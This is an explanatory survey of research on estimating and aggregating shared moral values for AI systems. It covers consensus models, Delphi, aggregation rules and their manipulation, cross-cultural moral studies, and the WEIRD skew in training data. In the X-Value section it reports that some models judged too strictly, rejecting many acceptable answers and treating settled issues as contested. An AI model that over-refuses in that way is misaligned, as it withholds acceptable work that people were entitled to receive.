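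Classical consensus theory also treats every question separately. It stores an estimated answer for each one, like a lookup table, and has nothing to offer on a question that nobody has answered. Gürkan and Suchow (2023), in *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus*, remove this restriction with a neural network. They take an existing embedding of each item and calculate the consensus from it:

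consensus of group g on item k = embedding of k · weights of group g

The dot means the model multiplies each number in the embedding by the group's weight for that position and adds up the results. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, 0.9 and 0.2, and a group's weights were 2 and −1. The group's consensus would be 1.8 − 0.2 = 1.6, which corresponds to about 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. A group with weights of −1 and 1 would have a consensus of −0.7, or about 0.33 on that scale. Once the model has learned a group's weights from the items people have rated, it can estimate the group's position on any other item with an embedding.

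The model can also find several consensuses at once. It assigns each respondent to one group and estimates separate weights for every group. Gürkan and Suchow use a Dirichlet process, a statistical tool that adds a group when the data support one, so they don't have to fix the number of groups in advance. This partly helps the woman who disagrees with her town, because the model can put her in a separate group if enough people answer as she does.

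Gürkan and Suchow tested the model on 40 datasets. In one, 5,000 internet users had rated jokes. In others, people had judged how risky various technologies and activities were, how healthy 172 foods were, or how effective 293 people were as leaders. Most of the datasets consisted of ratings of 1,000 computer-generated faces for traits such as trustworthiness. The researchers trained the model on about 80% of the items and had it predict the ratings of the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those ratings that the model explained, for a selection of the datasets:

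| Judgment | R² with one consensus | R² with several | Groups found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthiness of food (lay people) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 2 |
| Healthiness of food (experts) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 2 |
| Risks that participants listed | 0.47 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Risks of technologies | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4 |
| Effectiveness of leaders | 0.31 | 0.35 | 7 |
| Trustworthiness of faces | 0.29 | 0.34 | 8 |
| Funniness of jokes | 0.27 | 0.27 | 12 |

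The new model's average score over all 40 datasets was 0.33 with one consensus and 0.41 with several. The classical theory scored above zero on only two of them because it cannot use the content of a new item. When the researchers shuffled the numbers in the embeddings for the leadership data, the new model's score also fell to zero, so its predictions depend on the information in the embeddings.

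A single consensus was not the best fit for any of the 40 datasets. This doesn't rule out widely shared values, because some of the extra groups were tiny. For example, the model found two groups for the apparent age of a face but put almost everyone in one of them. In 23 datasets, one group contained at least half of the respondents.

The number of groups also depends on the model's assumptions. Gürkan and Suchow refitted the model to the leadership data several times, each time leaving out a different part. The full model found six or seven groups (the paper gives both figures). It found ten when they assumed that everybody had the same competence, two when they ignored individual leanings towards one end of the scale, and one when they ignored the tendency to favour the extremes. Each change made the predictions worse, which is a reason to prefer the full model. But the version with one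 group had an R² of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the full model, and that is a small difference to use in deciding whether people agree.

In the leadership data, the groups did not clearly match the respondents' demographics. If moral values follow the same pattern, a method that groups people by country from the start could miss the most important divisions.

Gürkan and Suchow acknowledge that their model puts each person in exactly one culture, although people often belong to several and follow different norms in different settings. They also leave open how well it would resist manipulation. A respondent who knew how the model combined answers could exaggerate or coordinate with others to shift the consensus. The people who rated jokes had little reason to do this, but much more would be at stake if the results governed AI systems.

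None of the 40 datasets concerns moral values. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024) is closer in subject. It uses the continuous model to study what the public thinks about responsible AI.

### Predicting moral judgments

The most direct approach is to train a network on many situations paired with people's verdicts, so that it can predict the verdict on a new one. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues did this on a large scale in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. Their system, Delphi, takes a short description of a situation, returns a phrase such as "it's rude", and classifies the situation as good, bad or a matter of discretion. It can also output agreement or disagreement with a moral statement.

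The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million examples from four existing datasets. One of these is ETHICS, which *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* introduced. The data contain fewer than 1.7 million separate human judgments because the researchers created many examples by rewriting others. For instance, they replaced "kind" with "rude" in "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" and trained Delphi to disagree with the new statement. Most of the original judgments came from educated white crowdworkers in the United States.

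Jiang and colleagues started from a language model with 11 billion weights that had already been trained on questions about common sense. They trained it further, adjusting the weights to make the recorded verdict on each situation more probable. The resulting model, Delphi, learned to use context. It classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

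On examples outside its training data, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. The comparison favours Delphi because it had trained on examples from the same collection. GPT-3 rose to 82.8% once its prompt contained some examples, so part of the original gap was probably due to the lack of examples showing the kind of answer the test required. These models are also old now.

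In the same experiments, Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on only 0.1% of the examples, compared with 93.2% after training on all of them. This bears on whose morality Delphi learned, because most of what it needed must have been in the original language model, which had learned from large amounts of text by unidentified authors. The crowdworkers' verdicts may have done more to draw out this knowledge than to supply it.

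Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", made by combining 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 social groups. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall, and with about 6% of those about socioeconomic groups such as poor or homeless people. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2%. One explanation is that Delphi had learned both how the world treats poor people and how people think it should treat them, and that the wording determined which of these its answers reflected. A system meant to report values should distinguish between the two.

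Delphi classified eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people find it offensive. Jiang and colleagues report that it also makes mistakes people rarely make on unusual queries, such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs." Its average accuracy of 92.8% on everyday situations is weak evidence of how it handles cases like these.

### Olson's objection

In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, the computer scientist Taylor Olson (2022) objects to learning morality from examples. He argues that the moral beliefs of a system that learns only from data depend entirely on that data. A system trained on good judgments will reproduce them, but it would have reproduced bad ones just as readily, so it is right only by luck. He includes an early version of Delphi in this criticism. His main illustration is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft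 released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within a day, users had taught it to repeat racist and sexist abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it.

Olson accepts that a system has to learn conventions from other people, since there is no other way to find out what to wear to a meeting. He thinks basic moral norms are different, because a person who understands why hitting people is wrong will not change their mind when an authority permits it. Psychologists have used questions about such cases to study when children learn to distinguish morality from convention.

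Olson proposes a similar test for machines. Researchers would first train a system on correct judgments, then train it again on data with the judgments reversed, such as "you should hit others with a bat". A system that passes would change its answers about conventions but not about morality, and could justify its moral answers from basic principles. Olson did not run the test. Delphi would almost certainly fail it, because the same training process sets all of its weights, and nothing prevents retraining from changing the ones behind its answers on murder.

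Olson wants to give systems foundational moral principles against which they can check what they learn. He acknowledges the obvious objection that somebody has to choose those principles, so the system would depend on its designers instead of its data. He answers that very abstract principles depend less on any one society's outlook, but he doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

Jiang and colleagues respond to the same worry without naming Olson. They give two reasons for starting from examples. One is that machines have trouble applying abstract rules to real situations, where rules often conflict. For example, lying to protect a loved one's feelings is kind but dishonest. The other is that researchers who write rules put more of their own values into the system than researchers who collect other people's judgments.

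Jiang and colleagues find a precedent in Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that philosophers look for patterns in people's judgments about many cases. Rawls had in mind the considered judgments of competent people, which is a higher standard than paid crowdwork. He later argued that ethics has to both adjust principles to fit considered judgments and reject popular judgments that conflict with principles of justice. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as one half of this method and describe two attempts to add the other half.

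For the first attempt, Delphi+, the researchers chose about 78,000 queries that the public had put to an online demonstration, many of them about race, gender and other social identities. Crowdworkers corrected Delphi's answers, and the researchers trained a new version on the results. Its answers contradicted 0.7% of the human rights statements, down from 1.3%. This is an improvement, but it doesn't answer Olson, because the corrections are just more data, and corrections from prejudiced crowdworkers would have made Delphi+ worse.

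Delphi-Hybrid extends Delphi with ten fixed rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It breaks a situation into parts, collects Delphi's judgment of each, adds judgments from the rules, and looks for the verdict that leaves the fewest contradictions. When asked about mass genocide for the greater good, it can set aside Delphi's approval of "a greater good" in favour of the rule against killing. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on queries designed to mislead it and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank.

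Delphi-Hybrid is a better answer to Olson, because the rule against killing would remain even if the data changed. But it makes it harder to defend a system's actions by appealing to what people agree on. If fixed rules can overrule the data, the output no longer represents only what the people in the data believe, and the researchers who picked Gert's rules had a say that nobody else did. A defender could include only rules that people across cultures endorse, but would then need a way to find those rules before training the system.

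### Which of these methods could find a shared value

Suppose researchers asked people in 20 countries a few hundred moral questions, such as whether a doctor should tell a dying patient her prognosis. They could apply any of these methods to the answers.

A contrastive network such as UniVaR or CALM would be poorly suited to finding what the countries share, because it is trained to find features that distinguish one country from another. If people everywhere valued compassion to the same degree, compassion would not help identify a country, so training would not reward the network for representing it. The embeddings might show that Japan's answers resemble South Korea's, but not which values make them similar, because the individual numbers in an embedding have no labels.

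Delphi only predicts answers. Trained on the pooled responses, it would return a verdict on the doctor's duty without showing whether 55% or 95% of people shared it, or whether the dissenters all lived in the same three countries. Researchers could train a separate version for each country and compare the verdicts, but each version would still only predict its own country's answers, and the researchers would have to decide how much agreement between the versions was enough. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that Delphi predicts judgments and does not prescribe moral truth, though they are optimistic that AI systems could one day learn moral universals.

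Of the three, only the neural version of consensus theory could directly identify a shared value. It estimates the position of each group it finds on every question, so researchers could look for questions on which all the groups take the same side. It could also reveal agreement or disagreement that cuts across national borders.

The theory may not apply to morality. Gürkan and Suchow chose subjects on which, in their view, consensus helps make an answer correct, such as who comes across as a good leader, and left out subjects they considered fully objective or fully subjective. Many philosophers deny that agreement could make a moral judgment correct. The proposal is compatible with their position because it rests on consent, not on the correctness of the shared values.

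A more practical limitation is that the model's predictions are weak for questions nobody has answered. Even when it allowed for several consensuses, the model left an average of 59% of the variation in ratings of new items unexplained, and those items were jokes, foods and faces. If the survey had asked about disclosing a diagnosis but not a prognosis, the model could still produce a figure for disclosing the prognosis. A hospital should treat that figure as a guess, since a group's views on the two can differ as sharply as they did in Jeddah.

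## Deciding which values count as shared

Even if a network correctly estimated what percentage of people in every culture endorse each value, its developers would still need an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many people's values into one list or ranking. Several rules are reasonable, and they can produce different results from the same data.

### Three rules and three winners

Suppose a world has three cultures. The large one has 70% of the population, the medium one 20% and the small one 10%. The table gives the percentage of people in each culture who endorse values A, B and C, followed by each value's score under three rules.

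| Value | Large culture | Medium culture | Small culture | Population average | Equal-culture average | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 95 | 40 | 30 | **77.5** | 55.0 | 30 |
| B | 75 | 72 | 70 | 73.9 | 72.3 | **70** |
| C | 60 | 90 | 95 | 69.5 | **81.7** | 60 |

Here, p is the percentage of people in a culture who endorse the value, w is the culture's share of the population, and n is the number of cultures. Σ means the sum over all cultures.

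population average = Σ (w × p)

equal-culture average = (Σ p) / n

minimum = the lowest p in any culture

A's population average is 0.7 × 95 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 30 = 77.5. A ranks first on the population average, C on the equal-culture average, and B on the minimum. A larger survey would not show which ranking to use.

The population average counts every person equally, as an election does. The economist John Harsanyi defended averages by arguing that someone who had an equal chance of being any person, and who wanted the best expected outcome, would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) contrasts this argument with Rawls's view. By analogy, a person picked at random from this imaginary world is more likely to endorse A than B or C. The drawback is that most people in two of the three cultures do not endorse A.

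An equal-culture average gives each culture the same weight, much as each state has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. The usual reason for this is fairness to small cultures, which might otherwise barely affect the result. But it treats individuals unequally, since each member of the small culture counts seven times as much as each member of the large one.

Ranking values by their minimum endorsement across cultures favours those that no culture widely rejects. The rationale resembles Rawls's argument that people who did not know their place in society would protect the worst position instead of gambling on the average. Neuman points out that such ignorance does not lead to one conclusion by itself, because the result depends on assumptions about matters such as risk. The analogy is also loose, because Rawls was concerned with liberties, opportunities and income, not levels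 of endorsement. Still, this rule probably suits the proposal best, because the claim that humanity would agree to a value is least convincing in a culture where most people reject it.

About 26% of the population does not endorse B, the winner under this rule. In a world of eight billion, that would be roughly two billion people. A ranking always has a winner, however weak the support, so developers who want to call a value shared also need a threshold. If they require a majority in every culture, B and C pass, but only B passes if they require two thirds. If they instead require three quarters of the whole population, only A passes. No value has 80% support in every culture.

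### How people could manipulate the result

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) separates three decisions that the builders of such a system have to make: standing (whose values count), measurement (how to find out what those values are) and aggregation (how to combine them). The builders cannot make these decisions by asking what society values, because the answer depends on the decisions.

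Suppose the people of the imaginary world voted on whether to use the population average or the equal-culture average, and everyone supported the one that ranked their own culture's most popular value first. The large culture would vote for the population average and the other two for the equal-culture average. The population average would win with 70% of the vote if officials counted people, but the equal-culture average would win by two to one if they counted cultures. The result would therefore depend on whether people or cultures are counted equally, which is the question the vote was meant to settle.

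Baum is mainly concerned with manipulation, which he defines broadly as any action that shifts the aggregate in a direction the actor prefers. Developers could manipulate standing by counting only groups likely to agree with them. In Jeddah, for example, patients were much more likely than health workers to want the woman told of a poor prognosis, so a hospital could get a very different figure by choosing whom to count.

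Outsiders can also change who is alive to be counted. Baum imagines a country that invests in AI while its rival invests in weapons. The first country builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of all living humans. The rival then kills that country's population, so the system follows the rival's values. The example is extreme, but past killing already affects any count of living people. The genocide of Indigenous peoples left fewer people with their values, which tend to place more weight on nonhumans and future generations. A rule that counts everyone alive today equally so gives those values less weight than it would have without the genocide.

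People who design surveys can manipulate the results through wording. A survey could ask whether doctors should hide the truth from dying patients, or whether they should respect a son's wish to protect his dying mother. Both questions can describe a son asking a doctor not to tell his mother she is dying, but they would probably get different answers. Governments and companies can also change the values themselves through propaganda, and governments have used forced assimilation. But teaching ethics changes people's values too, and few would want to prevent that. Developers therefore need a standard for telling acceptable influence from unacceptable influence, and they can't get one by counting how many people hold each value.

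Respondents can manipulate the measurement by misreporting their values. In the example above, people in the small culture like C best, but B wins under the minimum rule. If 11 in 100 of them hid their support for B, B's minimum would fall from 70 to 59 and C would win. Those hiding their support would make up only 1.1% of the world's population. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, under common conditions, no voting system can remove the incentive to vote tactically.

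Developers could manipulate the averages by redrawing the boundaries between cultures, as politicians do with electoral districts. If they divided the large culture into four regions with identical opinions and counted each region as a culture, the equal-culture averages would become 75.0 for A, 73.7 for B and 70.8 for C. A would move from last place to first even though no one had changed their mind.

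Baum also notes that designers could choose an ethically defensible option for an indefensible reason. A company that wanted A to win could adopt the population average and credibly defend it by citing Harsanyi. Publishing the rule before collecting the data would make this harder, but the company might still be able to guess the result.

As one remedy, Baum considers combining aggregation with an independent ethical standard. For example, a system might mainly promote well-being and follow people's aggregated values where doing so reduces well-being only slightly. This would limit the damage from manipulated aggregation. Like the fixed rules in Delphi-Hybrid, however, it would weaken the claim that the system's values rest on agreement.

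### Seven values in 60 societies

The strongest evidence that some values are shared comes from anthropology. In *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested morality-as-cooperation, their theory that morality is a collection of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The problems come from the branch of game theory that studies situations in which everyone can gain. For instance, when two people want the same field, both do better if they leave it with whoever had it first than if they fight over it.

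The theory covers seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours and injuries
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting property

Curry and colleagues predicted that every culture would consider each of these good wherever it occurred, and that none would consider any of them bad.

They tested this on 600 ethnographic sources about 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files. Trained coders read 3,460 paragraphs on ethics and norms and recorded whether each one described any of the seven behaviours as good or bad. The coders made 962 such observations, and the behaviour was described as good in 961 of them. The exception came from a society that admired open theft because it displayed dominance. The values also appeared about equally often in each of six world regions.

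The 99.9% is a share of observations, not of societies or people. Coders found fairness praised in only nine of the 60 societies (15%). The absence of such passages for the other 51 is not evidence that those societies reject fairness or that they endorse it. The study also cannot supply the percentages that the three rules require. In effect, it uses a weaker rule that counts a value as shared if observers in many societies recorded approval of it and almost none recorded disapproval.

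The list also includes a value that would be a problem in an AI system. Returning injuries includes revenge, which 48 of 80 cultures prescribe, according to earlier data that Curry and colleagues cite. Few people would want a hospital's software to act on that, so developers would have to leave revenge out, and they would need a reason other than how widely it is shared.

### Counting words in 256 societies

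Reading thousands of paragraphs by hand takes a long time, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer program that counts words to extend the study to 256 societies. They began in 2020 and preferred a method whose workings anyone could inspect, so they did not use deep learning.

The researchers and five colleagues listed words and phrases for keeping or violating each of the seven values, such as "give-and-take" for reciprocity and "cowardly" for a failure of heroism. They added related words from WordNet, a large database of English, and removed the irrelevant ones. (WordNet had taken "member" to be a part of the body as well as someone in a group.) The program then calculated what percentage of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs on ethics belonged to each list. To validate the dictionary, they compared its results with the earlier hand coding. The table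 shows the percentage of societies in which each method found each value:

| Value | Hand coding, 60 societies | Dictionary, same 60 | Dictionary, 196 others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Family | 78% | 88% | 78% |
| Group loyalty | 73% | 95% | 88% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 69% |
| Heroism | 53% | 92% | 78% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 81% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 43% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 76% |

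The dictionary overcounted nearly every value, especially fairness. Heroism is not fully comparable because the dictionary also includes generosity under it. Alfano and colleagues argue that the error is probably about the same size in the 196 new societies as in the original 60, and that the seven values are therefore about as common in both. The use of moral words also varied little between world regions, which accounted for less than 6% of the variation in any of the seven values.

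The validation results were modest, however. The dictionary agreed with the human coders on about 80% of paragraphs. For family values, it flagged 579 of 2,436 paragraphs, but the coders had found the value in only 110 of them. A program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the coders on 94% of paragraphs but found no examples of the value. The dictionary also cannot distinguish praise from criticism, since "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. The study therefore shows that ethnographers in many places wrote about these subjects, but its claim that people approve of them depends on the earlier hand coding.

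Alfano and colleagues also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent counterexamples. One ethnographer wrote that the Navajo expect people to repay every debt, but another reported that they recognise no moral obligation to return a gift. The !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. Several societies admire some kinds of theft. Bedouin described stealing an enemy's cattle as a proud exploit, and Pashtun adults encouraged children to steal from other houses as a sign of self-reliance.

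In their view, these cases seem to show moral values competing, rather than a society rejecting one of them outright. This is plausible for theft, where bravery competes with respect for property. Greek shepherds admired the skill of an animal thief who wasn't caught, while still regarding the theft as wrong. This explanation fits the !Kung San less well, because the ethnographer describes them as having no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity. Also, if researchers can explain every society that praises theft by pointing to some other value, hardly any observation could count against the claim that all societies value property.

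### Forty million decisions about car crashes

The Moral Machine asked people to judge specific cases instead of stating their general values. Players saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose who would die. In *The Moral Machine Experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The cases differed on nine factors, including the number of people, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

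Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than elderly ones, which means that they chose the young in about three quarters of the direct choices. Even this strong preference had a substantial minority against it. Each preference ran in the same direction among men and women, religious and less religious players, and every other pair of groups the researchers compared.

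The researchers then grouped 130 countries by how similar their preferences were and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists mostly of Latin America, France and places with French influence. Compared with players in the other clusters, those in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for the young, and those in the Southern cluster had a much weaker preference for humans over pets.

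Only two preferences were about equally strong in all three clusters, a moderate one for sparing people crossing legally and a weak one for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Neither is among the strongest worldwide. Developers looking for shared values would therefore have to choose between the values with the most support and those whose support varies least. Equal cluster averages can also hide differences between countries, since players in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of illegal crossing.

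Critics often object to the Moral Machine's sample, which consists of volunteers who found a game on the internet. The countries in the cluster analysis had between 101 and 448,125 respondents, so the pooled results give most weight to the places where the game was popular. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the players selected themselves, but defend the results by reporting that players in countries culturally closer to the United States in World Values Survey data also answered more like American players, with a correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that the differences between countries are not just noise. It does not show that the players represent their countries, because young internet users in two similar countries would probably resemble each other too.

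Some of the preferences would also make poor rules. Players were somewhat more willing to spare executives than homeless people, and athletes than overweight people. German ethical guidelines from 2017 prohibit self-driving cars from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, which conflicts with the preference for sparing the young, one of the strongest in the data. Awad and colleagues do not think policymakers must follow the public here, though they expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

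### When one answer hides several

A single global figure can hide clusters like these. Suppose half of a population thinks the hospital should tell the woman everything today, and the other half thinks it should speak only to her son. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average answer could be 3, even though nobody chose 3. A system that followed the average might send her a vague message about results that need discussion, which everyone would consider wrong.

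Neuman warns that language models are prone to hiding disagreements over values. Developers often train them to acknowledge all perspectives, avoid offence and recommend compromise, so a model may give a single moderate answer that sounds wise even when people fall into several clusters with incompatible values. Agreement between such answers then reflects the training rather than agreement among people.

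The three aggregation rules have a similar weakness, because they start from one percentage per culture. In the imaginary world, 75% of the large culture endorses B. That culture could consist of two communities, one with three quarters of its people, where 95% endorse B, and one with the remaining quarter, where 15% do. If the researchers treated the smaller community as a separate culture, the minimum for B would fall from 70% to 15%, and B would no longer win. That community would have 17.5% of the world's population, more than the small culture that already counts separately.

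The neural version of consensus theory could find such clusters, but someone must decide how large a cluster has to be before it can block a value. If a single person is enough, almost no value will pass, but if only large clusters count, the rule will miss persistent minorities. Neuman notes that developers could weight people's views by population, expertise, vulnerability or past exclusion, and argues that none of these choices is neutral.

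### Separating settled issues from disputed ones

A system could first decide whether people agree about an issue, instead of seeking one answer to every question. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) takes this approach in X-Value, a benchmark that tests whether language models can judge the values expressed in a text. X-Value contains 4,750 question-answer pairs, in 14 languages, on public issues such as migration, religion and bioethics.

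Native speakers first labelled each issue as consensus or plural, and as global or regional. A consensus issue has a broadly recognised legal, scientific or ethical standard, such as the protection of children's rights, while a plural issue, such as the merits of different political systems, has no single standard. The speakers then judged the answer. An acceptable answer upholds the standard if the issue is a consensus one, or covers more than one mainstream view without pushing one side if it is plural. An answer failed if it broke even one requirement.

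Chen and colleagues tested ten leading models. The models matched the human verdict on 69% to 76% of the answers when given only a short definition, and on 74% to 83% when given a detailed checklist. But the checklist made some of them too strict. GPT-5.2 caught 95% of the unacceptable answers but also rejected 63% of the acceptable ones. Any rule that lets one objection decide the outcome, including the minimum rule, has this practical disadvantage, because a system allows less as it checks for more objections.

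Some models also mistook settled issues for contested ones. GPT-5.4 rejected answers in Spanish that supported reproductive rights because they left out opposing views, although the annotators considered the matter settled in Spain. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same with answers in Urdu that opposed removing women from jobs or the media. A model that cannot reliably tell whether an issue is settled may apply the wrong standard.

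The human labels don't measure agreement either. Two native speakers assessed the material in each language, and a third settled their differences. If they couldn't reconcile them, the researchers replaced the example. The annotators followed written criteria but didn't survey anyone, and a law in force could be enough to count as a regional consensus. A government could therefore create such a consensus by passing a law that most of its citizens dislike.

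Chen and colleagues measured agreement between cultures by having a language model judge 500 examples while playing a native of each place. Its Arab and German verdicts matched less than 70% of the time, as did its French and Russian ones. These verdicts have the same weaknesses as other synthetic answers.

Labelling an issue as plural works well when the system has to write an essay, since an essay can present several views. But a hospital system that labels the son's request as plural still has to decide whether to send his mother the message.

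### When shared values conflict

The main objection to the search for shared values is that people agree about values in the abstract but disagree when those values conflict in a particular case. Nearly everyone may endorse both honesty and compassion, but the two conflict in the son's request, because an honest message might cause his mother great distress. To decide the case, the system needs a priority between them. A list of values that everyone endorses doesn't provide one, since two cultures with identical lists could rank the values in opposite orders.

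The evidence supports this objection. Yao and colleagues found that people's general answers about values were almost useless for predicting which value they would put first in a given situation. The ethnographies that Alfano and colleagues read describe similar conflicts. In Montenegro, people outside a feud badly wanted it to end but also deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge to protect its honour. A list of Montenegrin values would include both group harmony and reciprocity, but it would not show whether to stop the feud.

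The seven cooperative values give little help with the woman's case. They don't include honesty or a person's control over information about her own health. Family duty is on the list, but it could support either the son, who wants to protect his mother, or a daughter who thinks her mother deserves the truth.

It would not be enough for the network to learn people's priorities as well. Suppose the population has three groups of equal size, and everyone accepts that the hospital should override the son only if honesty matters more than sparing the woman distress and her interests matter more than her family's wishes:

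| Group | Honesty matters more than sparing her distress | Her interests matter more than her family's wishes | Override the son |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the two priorities has majority support, so a system that combined them would override the son, even though two thirds of the people oppose overriding him. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. A system can reason correctly from values most people hold and still do something most people reject. Researchers could avoid this result by asking people directly about the case, but they cannot ask about every case in advance.

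Universalists, who hold that some moral values are common to all cultures, can reasonably reply that different practices may express the same value. Alfano and colleagues compare moral practices to eating utensils, which differ from place to place but serve the same purpose. A family that hides a prognosis and a family that discusses it may both be caring for a dying relative. They may disagree mainly about facts, such as whether the news would destroy her hope. A conflict between two values is also difficult only if people care about both. The son presumably places some value on honesty, and the doctor on sparing the mother distress.

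Evidence that the seven values are universal is a good answer to someone who claims that cultures have no values in common. It is less useful to a hospital that has to decide what to do when those values conflict. The theory of morality-as-cooperation predicts that societies facing different problems of cooperation will prioritize different values, so they could keep disagreeing about such conflicts even if they share all seven.

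Universalists can still argue that shared values rule some options out. No plausible ordering of honesty, compassion and family duty would allow the hospital to leave the woman in pain or to hide her prognosis because explaining it takes too long. A cautious system could act only when every culture's priorities led to the same action. It could arrange pain relief and book an appointment with her doctor, but it would have no shared answer on whether to send the message. While the message remains unsent, the son gets what he asked for, so doing nothing would not be neutral.

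## Overrepresentation of dominant groups and rich countries

Every aggregation rule starts from an estimate of how many people endorse a value. Developers get these estimates from surveys, web text and ratings, and a disproportionate share of this data comes from rich, educated and English-speaking people. Psychologists use the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) for the populations they study most. If a network learns mostly from WEIRD people, a value that is popular among them can look universal.

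### From people to web text

The UN's digital technology agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet and two billion don't. IT-Online's *Despite 6,3bn people online, digital divides persist* (2026) reports that 93% of people in high-income countries are online, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Worldwide, it puts internet use at 82% among urban residents and 63% among rural ones, and at 79% among men and 74% among women. Online text from a low-income country therefore comes from a minority of its people, who are probably more urban and more male than the rest.

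Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in mid-August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%. OBDILCI's *www state of multilingualism*, which counts pages instead of sites and partly relies on estimates, puts English at 20.1%, Chinese at 19.0%, Spanish at 7.7% and Hindi at 3.8%. But among the million most visited sites, it finds only 2.8% of pages in Chinese and 0.8% in Hindi. A developer who collects text from popular sites will therefore get a different mix of languages from one who samples the whole web.

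On the lower estimate, English's share of the web isn't far above its share of speakers. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, put the number of English speakers in 2021 at about 1.35 billion, roughly 17% of the world's population. Training data can be much more lopsided. Johnson and colleagues report that 93% of the training text for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was in English, with about 181 billion English words and 190 million Chinese ones. The web's imbalance can't explain a gap this large, so the choice of what to collect and keep must have added to it.

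Many developers start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* uses statistics from a 2026 crawl to list 122 languages that each account for less than 0.1% of pages. The total of 1.7 billion is rough, because the table gives speaker numbers for only seven of them. Common Crawl's language detector recognises only 160 of the world's several thousand languages, according to Vaughan (2025), an engineer at the foundation that runs the archive. Volunteers have begun to suggest pages in languages other than English, but when he wrote, 67 people had contributed just over 4,700 addresses, a tiny addition to an archive of billions of pages.

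### Who rates the answers

Developers then adjust a model using people's ratings of its replies, and the raters are unrepresentative too. Johnson and colleagues describe PALMS, a dataset that OpenAI made to bring GPT-3's output closer to human rights principles. Of its raters, 77% were white and 74% were US citizens. PRISM, the collection of conversations that Yao and colleagues used, was designed to be more representative and drew participants from 75 countries. But *PLURAL* points out that over 65% of them were white and over 40% came from the United States or the United Kingdom.

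Training a language model further to work as a chatbot can change its opinions considerably. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites research by David Rozado that used political questionnaires. Models that had learned only from text gave fairly neutral answers, while the versions that developers had trained further as chatbots leaned left. Collecting text from more countries would not correct a lean that arises at this later stage.

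### Which people the models resemble

*Which Humans?* (2023), by Mohammad Atari and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration of the WEIRD lean. It compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT models with those of people around the world, including answers from the World Values Survey. The models' answers most resembled those of people in WEIRD societies, and the resemblance weakened as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased.

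A year later, Yan Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on Inglehart and Welzel's map of cultures. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the researchers told the models to answer as someone from a particular country, the later models' answers moved closer to that country's in 71% to 81% of cases, but the general lean towards English-speaking and Protestant European values remained.

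Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma 4 to answer as a typical human being. Its answers fell among those of Catholic European countries. When they asked it to answer as the average person in other countries, its answers moved towards those of each country but consistently stopped short.

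Czolgowski and Iyasele tested three language models and found that none matched its home country best. They had Gemma 3 from the United States, Bielik from Poland and Qwen3 from China answer World Values Survey questions in the roles of 63 types of people from the three countries, such as an older Polish woman with little education. They then measured how far each model's answers would have to move along the answer scale to match those of real respondents, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for the greatest possible distance. Qwen3 did worst of all on Chinese people, with a distance of 0.436.

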